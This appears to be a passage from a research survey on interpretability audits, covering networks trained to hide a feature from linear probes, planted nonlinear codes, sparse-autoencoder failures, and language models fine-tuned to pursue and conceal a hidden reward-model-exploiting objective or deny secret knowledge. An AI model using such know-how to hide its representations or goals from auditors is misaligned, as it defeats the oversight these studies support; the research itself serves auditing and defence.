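| After layer L | 96% |

The ReLU in layer L removes the linear copy of "country". For 53 of the layer's 64 neurons, the weighted sum that enters the ReLU is negative for nearly every sentence, so the ReLU turns it into zero. A linear probe on those 53 sums predicts "country" with 98.1% accuracy, while a probe on the other 11 is right only 47.6% of the time.

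The radial copy exists before this ReLU. Classifying sentences by their distance from the centre is 93.1% accurate on the weighted sums that enter the ReLU and 94.8% accurate on its outputs. Taking weighted sums can rotate or stretch an arrangement of points but cannot turn a linear code into a radial one, so the previous layer must already contain both copies.

With 53 neurons almost always at zero, layer L has only about 11 working dimensions. This is consistent with seven neurons being enough to predict "country" with 96.3% accuracy, and with the quadratic probe no longer improving after about twelve directions. A nonlinear search also takes little compute, because eleven neurons have only 66 squares and pairwise products, few enough to fit with 1,500 sentences.

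The next layer makes "country" linear again. Each of its 16 most important neurons for this feature is zero on one side of a line in the plane and becomes more active as a point moves farther into the other side. The active sides face outwards in different directions, so the neurons' combined activity approximates distance from the centre. This is the two-dimensional version of adding ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) to get the absolute value of x. The lines are unevenly spaced, which the prize-winner says is why the boundary is an ellipse instead of a circle.

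An auditor who put a linear probe on every layer would therefore easily find "country". The dip in probe accuracy at the middle layer would also show that this layer encodes the feature nonlinearly. In a network where each layer receives input only from the one before, information present at one layer and again two layers later must also be present in between.

Tools that work on one layer at a time are more likely to miss the feature. A sparse dictionary has to be trained separately for each layer, so an auditor may train only one, possibly on the layer that lacks the linear copy. The puzzle network is therefore a valid test model for tools applied to layer L after the ReLU, but not for a sweep of all layers.

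A linear copy of the feature would be harder to eliminate in a transformer, where it tends to persist in the residual stream. The puzzle network has no residual stream, so it can lose its linear copy easily.

### Signs of deliberate training

The solvers disagreed about how the encoding arose. One described the training as ordinary and thought the shared axis saved space when the network ran out of directions. The prize-winner suspected adversarial training that penalised the network whenever a linear probe could read "country" at layer L.

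Lack of space is an unlikely cause, since the layer has 64 neurons for eight features and 53 of those neurons are idle. Even the 11 active neurons could give each feature its own direction. Hoang also trained a new classifier with the same general design. It had three neurons reserved for a later experiment, but nothing in its loss discouraged linear codes, and a linear probe for "country" at the corresponding layer had an AUC of 0.9996.

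The weights of layer L also suggest that the classifier was deliberately trained to hide "country" from linear probes. A linear probe can read "country" almost perfectly from the previous layer, and the 11 active neurons compute weighted sums of that layer's outputs. For a linear probe to fail on all 11 sums together, their weights must nearly cancel the difference between the average sentence with a country and the average sentence without one. Training on the eight labels alone gives no obvious reason to cancel a useful signal in the active neurons and keep it in the 53 that almost never fire. A penalty applied after the ReLU would explain both facts, because it would affect the active neurons but not the values that the ReLU sets to zero.

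This remains an inference from the finished network, and it is unclear which penalty would work. When the XOR team tried to rebuild the puzzle model by making the two groups' averages match, a detectable linear trace remained, and stronger adversarial pressure made the layer unusable for the other features too. The puzzle network shows that a small classifier can use a radial code, but it is weak evidence that networks develop such codes without being trained to.

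### No result for sparse dictionaries

None of these four solutions reports training a sparse dictionary on layer L. They provide good evidence about probes and activation edits, but they don't show whether a dictionary would have exposed "country".

We can predict from the earlier arithmetic that single latents could mark outlying groups, such as sentences that mention food but no country, but that none could respond only to sentences with a country. Evidence for this would be a food latent that activates more weakly when the sentence also names a country.

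## Choosing the shape first and checking that the model uses it

For the third task of its competition, BlueDot asked entrants to train their own network to store a feature in an even stranger way than the puzzle network did. Four entries are useful here because their builders chose a geometry in advance and then measured whether the network used it. All four are forum posts about tiny networks with the same basic design as the puzzle network, and three have a single author, so they show what can go wrong with a planted code but not how often it does.

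### A sphere and a helix

Hoang reserved three of the 64 neurons in layer L for "country" and left the rest free. In one version, sentences with a country lie on a small sphere and the others lie on a larger sphere around it. The other version uses a tube around one turn of a helix, with sentences that mention a country close to the curve in the middle of the tube and the others farther from it. Both codes are radial because they represent "country" by distance from a centre, which is a point for the spheres and a curve for the helix. Both groups are meant to cover the whole shape. Hoang notes that if sentences with a country sat at the sphere's north pole and the others at the south pole, the code would be essentially linear.

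The labels show whether a sentence mentions a country, but they don't assign it a place on the shape. Hoang therefore compared whole batches of sentences with random points from the target shape, so a sentence could land anywhere on the shape as long as the batch filled it. A helix with three turns failed because the later layers could not decode it reliably.

Hoang added the constraints in stages and took several measurements after each stage. The table gives three of them, with the sphere's result before the helix's. The first is how well distance from the centre or curve separates the two groups in the intended order. The second is the AUC of a linear probe on all 64 neurons. For the third, Hoang replaced the three reserved values with a point from the "country" part of the shape, then with a point from the other part, and recorded the difference in the network's log odds for "country".

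| Stage | AUC of distance | AUC of linear probe | Effect of edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values confined to the shape | 0.20 / 0.12 | 0.9996 / 0.9997 | 0.02 / 0.04 |
| Sentences spread over the shape | 0.56 / 0.31 | 0.9993 / 0.9994 | 0.02 / 0.04 |
| Each group in its own part | 0.9998 / 0.9996 | 0.9998 / 0.9997 | 0.02 / 0.04 |
| Trained for use, with less linear access | 0.9997 / 0.994 | 0.57 / 0.67 | 3.08 / 1.90 |
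| Fewer copies in the other 61 neurons | 0.9997 / 0.993 | 0.62 / 0.60 | 3.50 / 2.69 |

After the third stage, the geometry looked right. Distance separated the groups almost perfectly, and the sentences covered nearly all of each shape. But the edit changed the odds of "country" by only about 2% for the sphere and 4% for the helix. The later layers could answer correctly from the linear copy still held in the other 61 neurons, and the loss did not reward them for also reading the three reserved neurons.

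At this stage, both networks would have failed two of the four checks on a planted encoding, because they barely used the planted code and a linear copy remained.

In the fourth stage, Hoang trained the later layers to respond to the reserved neurons and also penalised linear access to "country". The same edit now multiplied the odds by about 22 for the sphere and 7 for the helix. The average AUC across the eight tasks fell slightly, from 0.996 to 0.980 for the sphere and from 0.995 to 0.974 for the helix. Because Hoang made both changes in one stage, the results don't show whether the later layers needed training to read the shape or would have used it once the easier linear copy was weakened.

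Both models still have some linear traces. In the last stage, the linear AUC fell for the helix and rose for the sphere, ending at about 0.6 for both. Coverage of the helix also became less even once Hoang trained the model to use it. If the two groups clustered along different parts of the curve, that alone would let a linear probe partly tell them apart.

There is also no fully matched control, which would store "country" along a direction in the same three neurons. Hoang's ordinary classifier shows that the architecture can do the task, but it isn't matched in this way.

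### Evidence that the later layers depend on the shape

Hoang then froze the final models and set the reserved values to zero for every sentence. This reduced the AUC of the network's own "country" output from above 0.99 to 0.53 for the sphere and 0.57 for the helix. The later layers therefore got little usable information about countries from the other 61 neurons.

Hoang also swapped the reserved values between sentences with and without a country. This changed the log odds for "country" by 4.4 for the sphere and 7.2 for the helix, roughly 90 and 130 times the average change in the other outputs. This interchange intervention uses values the network itself produced, whereas the edit in the table inserts artificial points.

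The distinction matters because *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that an edit can make a model behave as if a feature had changed by activating a dormant pathway. A response to an inserted point therefore shows that the later layers can react to the reserved neurons, but it doesn't show that they normally rely on them. The drop in AUC after Hoang removed the code is better evidence that the later layers rely on those neurons.

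The size of an effect can also mislead. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compared learned edits with copying a network's whole state from one input to another, which involves no learning. When training rewarded edits for having a large effect, they often had a larger effect than the whole-state copy. In one small language model, swapping a single learned direction moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input. This can happen because the effects of perpendicular parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole, so one part's effect can exceed the total if the remaining parts have the opposite effect.

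Hoang's case is slightly different because the training changed the network and left the edit fixed. But it also rewarded a large response to the edit, so an effect of 3.5 needs a reference. In the puzzle architecture, each layer takes input only from the previous one, so copying all 64 activations from another sentence reproduces that sentence's output exactly. The resulting change in output is an easy reference, and a builder could report the effect of the three reserved neurons as a share of it.

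### The same gap in larger models

Even networks without planted encodings can contain information they don't use. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) therefore advises researchers to distinguish information they can decode from information that later computations use.

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a vision transformer to count objects and found that the places where a linear probe could read the count were not always the places that affected the answer. In the final layers, the probe could read the count from image patches containing objects with over 90% accuracy, but swapping those patches' activations between images no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, the probe read the count poorly from such patches, but swapping a single patch's activations could change the answer from one object to two. A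 probe that fails at some location is therefore weak evidence that the location is unimportant.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap within a single probe. They used a sparse autoencoder to split a truth probe for Google's Gemma-2-9B into features. Some features that the probe weighted heavily also strongly influenced the model's true-or-false answer, according to the model's gradients. Removing these features flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with about 6% for features that ranked highly only for the probe and 1% for random ones.

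*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) is the closest counterpart to Hoang's experiment in a large model. Todd and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is four months after June?" The original model already represented the numbers involved as noisy circles. They trained it to bring these circles closer to an ideal shape, without scoring its answers. Accuracy rose from 36.3% to 73.3%, compared with 71.9% after ordinary training on the answers.

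The sharper circles alone do not seem to explain the improved answers. When the team copied only the circle coordinates from the trained model into the original one, accuracy reached just 37.3%. Copying the 16 directions in which the two models differed most recovered most of the gain, so the training must have made useful changes outside the circles it targeted.

The team got a similar result with a helix that tracks how many characters a line of text contains. Training on the shape reduced the average error in placing line breaks from 13.5 to 7.3 characters, but copying the helix alone reduced it only to 12.9. These experiments show that better behaviour after training on a shape is weak evidence that the shape caused the improvement. They don't test hidden codes, because linear probes can read the coordinates of these shapes.

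### A code that needs an address

The prize-winner who had described the puzzle network as a bullseye built a conjunctive code for "country" that uses eight of the 64 neurons as "lockers". Three other features (question, number and colour) form an address that selects one locker, which stores the country bit. Its partner stores the opposite value, and the other six stay neutral.

The address alone would not defeat a linear probe. If every address had its own separate pair, a probe could add up the eight selected lockers, subtract their eight partners and read the country bit, because all the unused lockers would be neutral. But eight lockers make only four pairs, so each pair has to serve two of the eight addresses. Suppose that colour distinguishes the two addresses that share lockers 1 and 2:

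| Colour | Country | Locker 1 | Locker 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | + | − |
| yes | no | − | + |
| no | yes | − | + |
| no | no | + | − |

Each locker pattern occurs once with a country and once without, so in a perfect version of the code even the most flexible decoder could not read "country" from the lockers alone. It would also need the colour label, which makes the code an exclusive or.

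In the trained network, a linear probe on all 64 neurons reached 63.6% accuracy. This does not necessarily mean that a linear copy survived, because the best linear classifier gets 75% on a balanced exclusive or. The lockers contained the right bit for 99.0% of test sentences, and the network's accuracy for "country" was 98.9%.

Rewriting the selected pair flipped the network's answer in 94.5% of cases, and setting every locker to neutral reduced accuracy to 0.503. Six of the other seven features hardly changed. The exception was "body part", which the network had partly stored in the same neurons.

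However, the network does not follow the address perfectly. Rewriting a random pair that the address had not selected flipped 28.7% of answers, when under the intended algorithm it should have flipped none. The later layers may be using a shortcut, such as adding up the differences within all four pairs before combining the result with colour. This would give the right answer on ordinary sentences, where three pairs are neutral, but would go wrong if someone edited one of those three. If so, the builder's answer key is right about where the bit is stored but wrong about how the network retrieves it.

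A quadratic probe read "country" with an accuracy of about 0.99. The table suggests why. The difference between two partner lockers, multiplied by the sign for colour, gives the answer, and adding these products for the four pairs covers all eight addresses. Each term is a product of two quantities, so a quadratic probe can represent the sum exactly.

Copies were harder to deal with than the code itself. Earlier versions of the network learned the lockers but also kept nonlinear copies of "country" in the other 56 neurons. In the final version, a small neural network trained to predict "country" from those 56 neurons still reached 0.666. A builder who tests only for linear copies would miss a nonlinear one, and could then wrongly blame a tool for reporting its location.

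### A ring in reserved dimensions

The team that had described "country" as an XOR with food planted a ring for sentiment. They placed it in the change from one hidden layer to the next, which they called the velocity. In two reserved dimensions of the velocity, sentences with positive sentiment were supposed to lie on a circle of radius 1, at angles unrelated to any label, and the others at the centre.

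The trained network came close, with average radii of about 0.87 and 0.02. A linear probe restricted to the two dimensions scored 0.32, which the team treated as chance. The output for sentiment was more than 90% accurate, and the outputs for the other features did not use the reserved dimensions.

In the team's own measurements, a linear probe could read sentiment from each hidden layer, and from the change between layers when given all 64 dimensions. This contradicts their claim that the encoding is invisible to linear tools at every step. The encoding is hidden only from an auditor who looks at the two reserved dimensions alone.

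The team also tried putting the ring directly into a layer that all eight features share. The ring's radius predicted sentiment with 0.98 accuracy, but a linear probe on the whole layer still reached 0.93. They attribute this to the network spreading a feature across many of a shared layer's dimensions, so that a linear probe can still read it from the others after a nonlinear copy is added in two of them. The sphere and helix had the same problem until Hoang trained against it.

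Reserving dimensions does help with interference between features. In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) trained small networks to compress and reconstruct colours, with red assigned to a chosen dimension. Deleting that dimension ruined the reconstruction of red, but it ruined cyan just as badly. Cyan is the opposite of red, so it probably occupied the other end of the same axis. When they added a dimension and trained the network to keep other colours away from red's dimension, deletion affected red and left cyan intact. The ring's reserved dimensions similarly keep other features out, but they don't remove copies of sentiment from the rest of the network.

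### Two disks that merged

Another solver, who had traced the puzzle's encoding of country to the food axis, tried to arrange the sentences that mention a country in two separate disks, but the network produced a single cloud. It still predicted "country" with 94.8% accuracy. A nonlinear probe had an AUC of 0.974, compared with 0.65 for a linear probe. In an earlier run, this solver had found that training a network against a linear probe can produce a nonlinear encoding even if nobody prescribes a shape.

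The solver concluded that a builder can suggest a geometry but cannot impose one. Hoang's results show that this is too general, and the solver's own explanation points to a simpler cause. The two disks apparently pulled on the sentences with equal force. If a loss adds up the squared distances to centres at +1 and −1, for example, a point at x pays

(x − 1)² + (x + 1)² = 2x² + 2

which is lowest at x = 0, halfway between the disks. A network that minimised such a loss would produce one cloud because that is what the loss asks for. Hoang's batch comparison avoids this problem, since every part of the target shape has to receive some sentences and a single cloud would leave most of it empty. The solver also thought that a heavier weight on the shape might have produced two disks, at some cost in accuracy or in how well the code resisted linear probes.

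### Most of these shapes are quadratic

A quadratic probe could probably decode most of these codes, as it did with the lockers. The squared distance from a fixed centre is a sum of squares, so the probe can represent the rule for the sphere or the ring exactly. The helix may be harder because the nearest point on the curve changes along the tube, so no single quadratic formula gives the distance. Hoang did not report a quadratic probe for either shape, so it is unclear whether the helix is any better hidden in practice.

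Quadratic probes take little compute on a layer of 64 neurons. A language model layer with 4,096 activations has about 8.4 million squares and pairwise products, so an auditor would have to narrow the search first. One way is to keep only the directions in which the activations vary most, which worked on the puzzle network. In a larger model, however, this step could discard a secret confined to a few dimensions that vary little.

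## Sparse dictionaries on simulated activations with known features

Researchers can test a sparse dictionary without building a network. They define a list of features, generate artificial activations from it, train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on those activations and compare what the SAE learned with the list. No model uses these activations, so the method cannot test whether a tool finds what a model relies on. But the true features are known exactly, and researchers can generate unlimited examples and change one property at a time.

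### Linear features that SAEs miss

A typical generator follows the linear representation hypothesis by multiplying each active feature's direction by a strength and adding up the results. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made an average of 20 active at a time. They matched these numbers in four SAE designs, with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active per example. Then they measured the cosine similarity between each true direction and the closest learned one.

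When all features were equally common, three of the designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 directions had a learned counterpart with a similarity above 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features. TopK keeps a fixed number of latents on every example, and Korznikov and colleagues think this strict limit reduces the number of wrong solutions that training can reach.

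They then varied how often each feature appeared, from about one example in 16 to one in 300,000. TopK's recovery fell to 43%, and the other three designs recovered 7% to 9%, though all four still explained about 71% of the variance. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones. This is a problem for audits, because a hidden trigger is usually designed to be rare.

The setting is hard for any SAE with a linear encoder. Two random directions in 100 dimensions have a typical cosine similarity of 0.1, so projecting an example onto one feature's direction picks up interference of about 0.5 from the other active features, compared with a signal of about 1. Even with perfect directions, a threshold of 1 would miss about half of the active features and switch on dozens of inactive ones. TopK's 99.9% shows that it learned the directions, but doesn't show whether its latents switch on at the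 right times.

*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) found an even wider gap between reconstruction and recovery. The data had 256 features in 64 dimensions, with at most about eight active on average. Some features could be active only alongside a "parent" feature, and the experiment was meant to show when an SAE switches from separating such pairs to merging them. In 200 training runs, no SAE recovered all the features and none merged a pair. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, yet only 0.42% of the features had their own latent with a similarity of at least 0.95.

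Doubling the training time in one setting did not help. In a further 3,300 runs with a more common optimiser, no SAE recovered all the features either, although a third had too few latents to do so. The best setting matched 4.6% of the features on average.

These SAEs were barely sparse, however. Between 23% and 48% of their latents were active on a typical example, which is at least 75 latents in a 64-dimensional space. An SAE can combine that many directions to reconstruct the activations without finding the right ones. Plascencia also tested only the oldest SAE design, which penalises the sum of the latents' strengths, and used only one random set of features. The result is therefore strong evidence against relying on reconstruction scores, but weaker evidence against SAEs in general.

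A larger and less crowded test gave better results. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) placed 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time, and added correlations and hierarchies like those in language. It scored each latent as a detector of its closest feature using F1, which combines false alarms and misses and is 1 for a perfect detector. The best SAEs reached about 0.88, while linear probes trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974. The best design was Matryoshka, one of the three that had failed in the more crowded test, so a design's rank in one simulation is weak evidence of its rank in another.

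Matching Pursuit, one design in this benchmark, picks its latents one at a time, each to fit what the earlier ones left unexplained. It reconstructed the activations best but had a poor F1 score. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, its reconstruction improved further, but it recovered the features less well. They conclude that a more flexible encoder can exploit the overlap between features without learning the features themselves.

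### Why overlapping features shrink

In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offer a mathematical explanation for some of these failures. They study an SAE that uses the same weights for encoding and decoding, applied to features whose directions oppose one another or form regular polygons. They prove that an optimal SAE of this kind projects the activations onto each true direction and sets negative results to zero.

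In one of their examples, three features have strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The first has its own axis, and the other two point in opposite directions along a second axis, so the activations are 0.5 and 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2. The SAE outputs strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The strongest feature now appears weaker than the first, and the third is missing. When three features have directions 120° apart and strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the SAE outputs 0.3, 0 and 0.

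The failure is not entirely due to the SAE. Strengths of 0.3 and 0.1 on the second axis would also leave 0.2, so no decoder could distinguish the two cases using only the activations. The problem disappears only when features are so rare that two are almost never active together, and Cui and colleagues prove full recovery in that limit.

### What a linear control has to match

All the features so far were linear, so these failures show why a nonlinear test model needs a matched linear control. Suppose a builder plants 100 radial secrets and BatchTopK finds 8. If BatchTopK also finds about 8 of 100 linear secrets planted under the conditions of the uneven-frequency test, the radial result is not strong evidence that SAEs cannot handle radial codes.

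The linear control has to match the nonlinear secret in frequency, since SAEs favour common features, and in strength and crowding, since both affect interference. The scoring method also needs controls. For the SynthSAEBench data, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) adds a perfect dictionary made from the true directions and activations, and spoiled dictionaries with random weights or shuffled decoder directions. If a score cannot separate the perfect dictionary from the spoiled ones, it cannot be used to judge how an SAE handles a radial code.

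### Circles and spheres

Suppose a feature, when present, puts the activations somewhere on a circle of radius 1 around zero. Four latents pointing right, left, up and down can rebuild every point exactly, with at most two active at once. The classic sparsity penalty adds up the latents' strengths, so the penalty for a point at 45° is 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41 with these four latents, but only 1 with a latent pointing directly at it. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove more generally that adding directions can lower the penalised loss even when the existing ones already rebuild the feature perfectly.

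A strict limit on active latents can also split a feature. If only one latent may be active, rebuilding the circle to within 10% of its radius takes 32 latents, and halving the error roughly doubles the number. For a sphere in three dimensions, Dalili and Mahdavi derive a bound that quadruples each time the error halves.

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) observed this splitting when they trained SAEs on a circle. With more latents, each covered a shorter arc, and the loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens. They worry that common curved features could use up latents that would otherwise learn rare features. In a numerical simulation with one such curved feature, an SAE with 100 million latents learned only 3 million features. They could not determine whether this happens in real models.

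The splitting stopped when Michaud and colleagues let the radius vary between 0.5 and 2. The loss levelled off early, so extra latents brought little benefit. A radial code needs a varying radius, so an SAE may well use only a few latents whose combined strength gives the radius, as in the earlier two-latent example. No single latent would then represent the secret. This is a prediction, because they did not encode a secret in the radius.

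Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, planted 48 shapes in 128 dimensions, including circles, spheres, tori and straight segments, with four present at a time. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents and varied the number allowed to be active from 3 to 25. For each shape, they checked how well a small group of latents, about as many as the shape has dimensions, could rebuild it. The groups rebuilt shapes best when about four latents were active. Unrelated shapes shared latents when fewer were active, and when many more were active, each shape was spread over redundant latents that were not specific to any part of it, which they call dilution. SAEs trained on Llama-3.1-8B also diluted curved features such as days of the week and colours.

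These shapes test radial codes because each one is centred on zero. The average activations are the same whether a shape is present or absent, so a probe fitted by logistic regression can't detect whether the shape is present. An SAE can. For example, a latent that covers one arc of a circle is inactive when the circle is absent, so the circle is present whenever any of its latents is active.

That advantage depends on the secret's absence being encoded at the centre. If radius 1 instead means the secret is present and radius 2 means it is absent, as with "country" in the puzzle network, a latent that responds at radius 1 will usually respond more strongly at radius 2. Its activity then no longer indicates that the secret is present.

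The straight segments are also centred, so they encode a position as a scalar but presence radially. A builder would need a different feature as the linear control, one that moves the activations in one direction whenever it is present, as the features in the earlier simulations did.

### Dictionaries built for curved features

A grouped dictionary replaces each latent's single direction with a block of several directions and limits the number of active blocks. A block with coordinates z₁ and z₂ has strength √(z₁² + z₂²), so all points on a circle centered at the origin have the same strength, and splitting the circle across several blocks has no benefit.

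Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, tested this idea on 128 planted features in 128 dimensions, half straight and half curved, with four present at a time. For each feature, they found the block that best predicted its presence and measured how much of the feature's variance that block reconstructed. They also tested two earlier designs, SMixAE and MFA, and repaired versions of both.

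| Dictionary | Average share of variance rebuilt |
|---|---|
| Three grouped designs | 0.93 to 0.97 |
| MFA, repaired | 0.88 |
| SMixAE, repaired | 0.85 |
| SMixAE, as published | 0.71 |
| Standard TopK SAE | 0.53 |
| MFA, as published | 0.38 |

The best possible score was 0.99. MFA did badly because it assumes that each example comes from a single component, but each example here was a sum of four. SMixAE cuts off negative coordinates, so a block can cover only part of a circle around zero. Allowing negative coordinates and choosing blocks by their strength fixed most of the problem.

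The comparison somewhat favors the grouped designs. A single direction can explain at most half the variance of a circle and a third of the variance of a sphere, so a standard SAE scored one latent at a time would do poorly on curved features however well it was trained. The simulated data also followed the grouped designs' assumptions exactly, with no noise. Results on real models are less clear-cut. In Mistral-7B, Dalili and Mahdavi found that 12 standard latents dominated the representation of months, compared with two groups in their own design. One of those groups contained the full ring of months in calendar order. On GPT-2, their design separated members of a concept family better but reconstructed the activations less accurately.

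For a radial secret, the useful output of a grouped dictionary is the block's strength, meaning the distance from zero within that block. If the secret sets the radius to 1 or 2, the auditor can recover it by thresholding the strength, but would still have to interpret the result correctly. Fel and colleagues interpret a block's strength as how strongly a concept is present, which would make the two radii look like a weak and a strong version of one ordinary feature.

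Each latent in a bilinear autoencoder is quadratic, a weighted sum of squares and pairwise products of the activations, so a single latent could equal x² for a radial code or a·b for an exclusive or. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms and Wiggins, 2026) reports that such latents reduce reconstruction error in language models. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) describes a latent for possessive pronouns such as "their" and "her" that was close to zero on 99% of 128,000 sampled activations, although nothing in its training rewarded sparsity. These results are encouraging, but the simulations with linear features show that good reconstruction is weak evidence of recovery, and the latents can't be checked against a language model's true features because those are unknown.

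A direct test would take little work. The builder could add two features to one of these generators: one whose radius is 1 or 2 depending on a secret bit, and another of the same frequency and average strength that stores its bit along a direction. After training standard, grouped and quadratic dictionaries on the same data, the builder would check whether any single latent or block predicts each bit. The planted-shape studies described here score whether a dictionary finds and rebuilds a shape, but they don't test whether it exposes a bit stored in the shape's radius. They also don't plant products of features or digits at different scales.

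### When a fragment is enough

Defenders of SAEs can reply that an auditor doesn't need the whole feature, since one odd latent may be enough to start an investigation. Splitting can make such a latent easier to find. If an auditor inspects a random 1% of the latents, the chance of seeing a secret stored in one latent is 1%. If 12 latents share it, the chance of seeing at least one of them is about 11%.

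Auditors may also be able to reassemble the fragments. Bhalla and colleagues recorded only whether each latent was on or off, then fitted a statistical model of which pairs tend to fire together or exclude each other. The groups matched the planted shapes, and decoding each group reconstructed its shape without any labels. On Llama, the method found groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and a previously unknown one for measurement uncertainty in scientific text. The more obvious method of grouping latents by comparing their directions did not work. But Bhalla and colleagues call regrouping a workaround, because many latents in real models respond to several things at once, which makes the groups less distinct.

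A latent that covers only part of a secret helps only if the auditor recognises it as suspicious. One that covers a twelfth of the secret's cases will probably get a narrow, harmless label. Plausible labels are also weak evidence that an SAE has found anything real. On Gemma-2-2B, Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with versions in which they froze some weights at random values or kept them close to those values. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained SAEs, and worked about as well for editing the model's knowledge.

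The defence is weakest for a secret stored at the inner of two radii. Latents usually respond more strongly at the outer radius, so an auditor who looks at each latent's top-activating inputs would see mainly examples where the secret is absent.

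## Secrets, objectives and triggers implanted in language models

Researchers who fine-tune a language model to hold a secret can check that the model acts on it, which they can't do with simulated activations. However, they don't choose how the model stores the secret. Most of their evidence about storage comes from tools that look for directions, so it is mainly evidence about linear traces.

### A hidden objective

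Anthropic planted its hidden objective in a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model learned to do whatever it believed reward models, which imitate human ratings, score highly, even when users would not want it. The training had three steps:

1. The team invented 52 biases of reward models. For example, reward models supposedly prefer recipes that contain chocolate and penalise advice to see a doctor.
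2. It trained the model on machine-written papers, memos and chat logs that present these biases as real research findings.
3. It fine-tuned the model on answers that exploit 47 of the biases, then used reinforcement learning with a simulated reward model that had those biases.

The last step, reinforcement learning, also taught the model to conceal its secret. The training included questions designed to extract the secret, and one of the 47 biases was that reward models give very low scores to answers that admit such flaws.

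The five remaining biases tested whether the model had learned an objective or only 47 separate behaviors. It began to exploit these five as well, although no training answer demonstrated them. It also exploited new biases described in invented news articles, more often than it adopted the preferences of other groups, such as mathematicians. Versions trained without the documents did this much less.

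Four teams who knew nothing about the training then investigated the model. To succeed, a team had to trace one odd behaviour, ending poems with a stanza about the poem itself, to reward-model biases. It also had to identify more than 90% of the biases.

| Team | Access | What led to the discovery | Hours until discovery | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, SAEs | An SAE feature | 1.5 | 1.5 |
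| 2 | Weights, training data, SAEs | Prefilled answers and SAE features | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, no SAEs | Prefilled answers and keyword search | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | No discovery | over 14 | over 70 |

All three successful teams found the invented documents, which made up one in 10,000 text sequences in the pretraining sample they received. Team 1's researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and inspected the most active SAE features. After going through almost 200 of them, the researcher found one that responded to documents about reward-model biases.

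Team 2 started by listing odd behaviours. One SAE feature led it to 44 training examples in which the builders had forgotten to delete a tag marking a hidden scratchpad. The team then used a prefill attack, writing the start of such a scratchpad for the model to continue, and found more odd behaviours. When the team put these behaviours into a single prompt, the eighth most active feature was about reward-model bias.

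Team 3 never used the weights. Its prefill attacks produced answers that mentioned reward models and an Oxford study, and searching for those terms would have turned up the documents. The team found them slightly sooner by luck, because it searched for the name of an invented person that also appeared in one of the documents. Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours.

Team 1, the fastest, used an SAE, but Anthropic later found that a small text-embedding model could do much the same job. A search for passages similar in meaning to Team 1's sentence ranked one of the invented documents 20th. This search doesn't use the audited model, so Team 1's success is weak evidence that the SAE extracted a secret from the model's activations.

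SAE features could reveal the bias even when the query was an example of biased behaviour, such as a chat in which the assistant adds chocolate to a recipe. Embedding search usually failed on these queries. Anthropic also looked at the token that opens the assistant's answer, where 83 of the SAE's million features were each active in more than 90% of ordinary chats. Two of those 83 were about reward-model bias.

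The middle layer therefore contains a linear trace of the idea that reward models are biased. It is less clear whether the objective itself is stored along that direction. Steering with the reward-bias features had large effects on biased answers, but for some biases it made those answers less likely when it should have made them more likely. These features are also active in nearly every chat, so an auditor has few inputs where they are inactive to use for comparison.

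In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) planted the same objective in Llama 3.3 70B and released the model with its training data. They reused Anthropic's documents but replaced the later training with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The new model's answers almost never disclosed the objective, even when the automated questioner had been given it or could write the start of the answer.

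Two techniques that had sometimes worked on Anthropic's model also failed. Making the model write the user's next message had revealed the biases in 1.2% of Anthropic's samples, and making it complete a third-person description of the assistant had worked in 11.4%.

The replication team then tried an SAE trained on ordinary Llama activations, without the invented documents. One of its 20 strongest features on the token that opens the assistant's answer was also active wherever the model exploited a bias, such as adding a country's population in brackets or recommending a film. The same feature responded to the invented documents. But in the original Llama it responds mainly to chemistry and other technical text, so an auditor might have dismissed it. The team ran no blind audit and doesn't know whether the feature would have helped. The team also recorded only where the feature is active,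 which doesn't show that the behaviour depends on the feature.

### A word, a gender and an encoded instruction

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to use a secret while denying that they know it:

- The Taboo model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", that never appears in its training data.
- The User Gender model gives advice as if every user were female, or in another version male.
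- The Side Constraint model follows an extra instruction, such as "reply in Polish", written in Base64, a standard code that turns data into letters and digits.

The first two use Gemma 2 9B and the third uses Llama 3.3 70B. The team checked that each model acts on its secret. For example, the User Gender model had to choose between two answers, where the right one depended on the user's gender. The models did about as well as the original models with the secret in the prompt.

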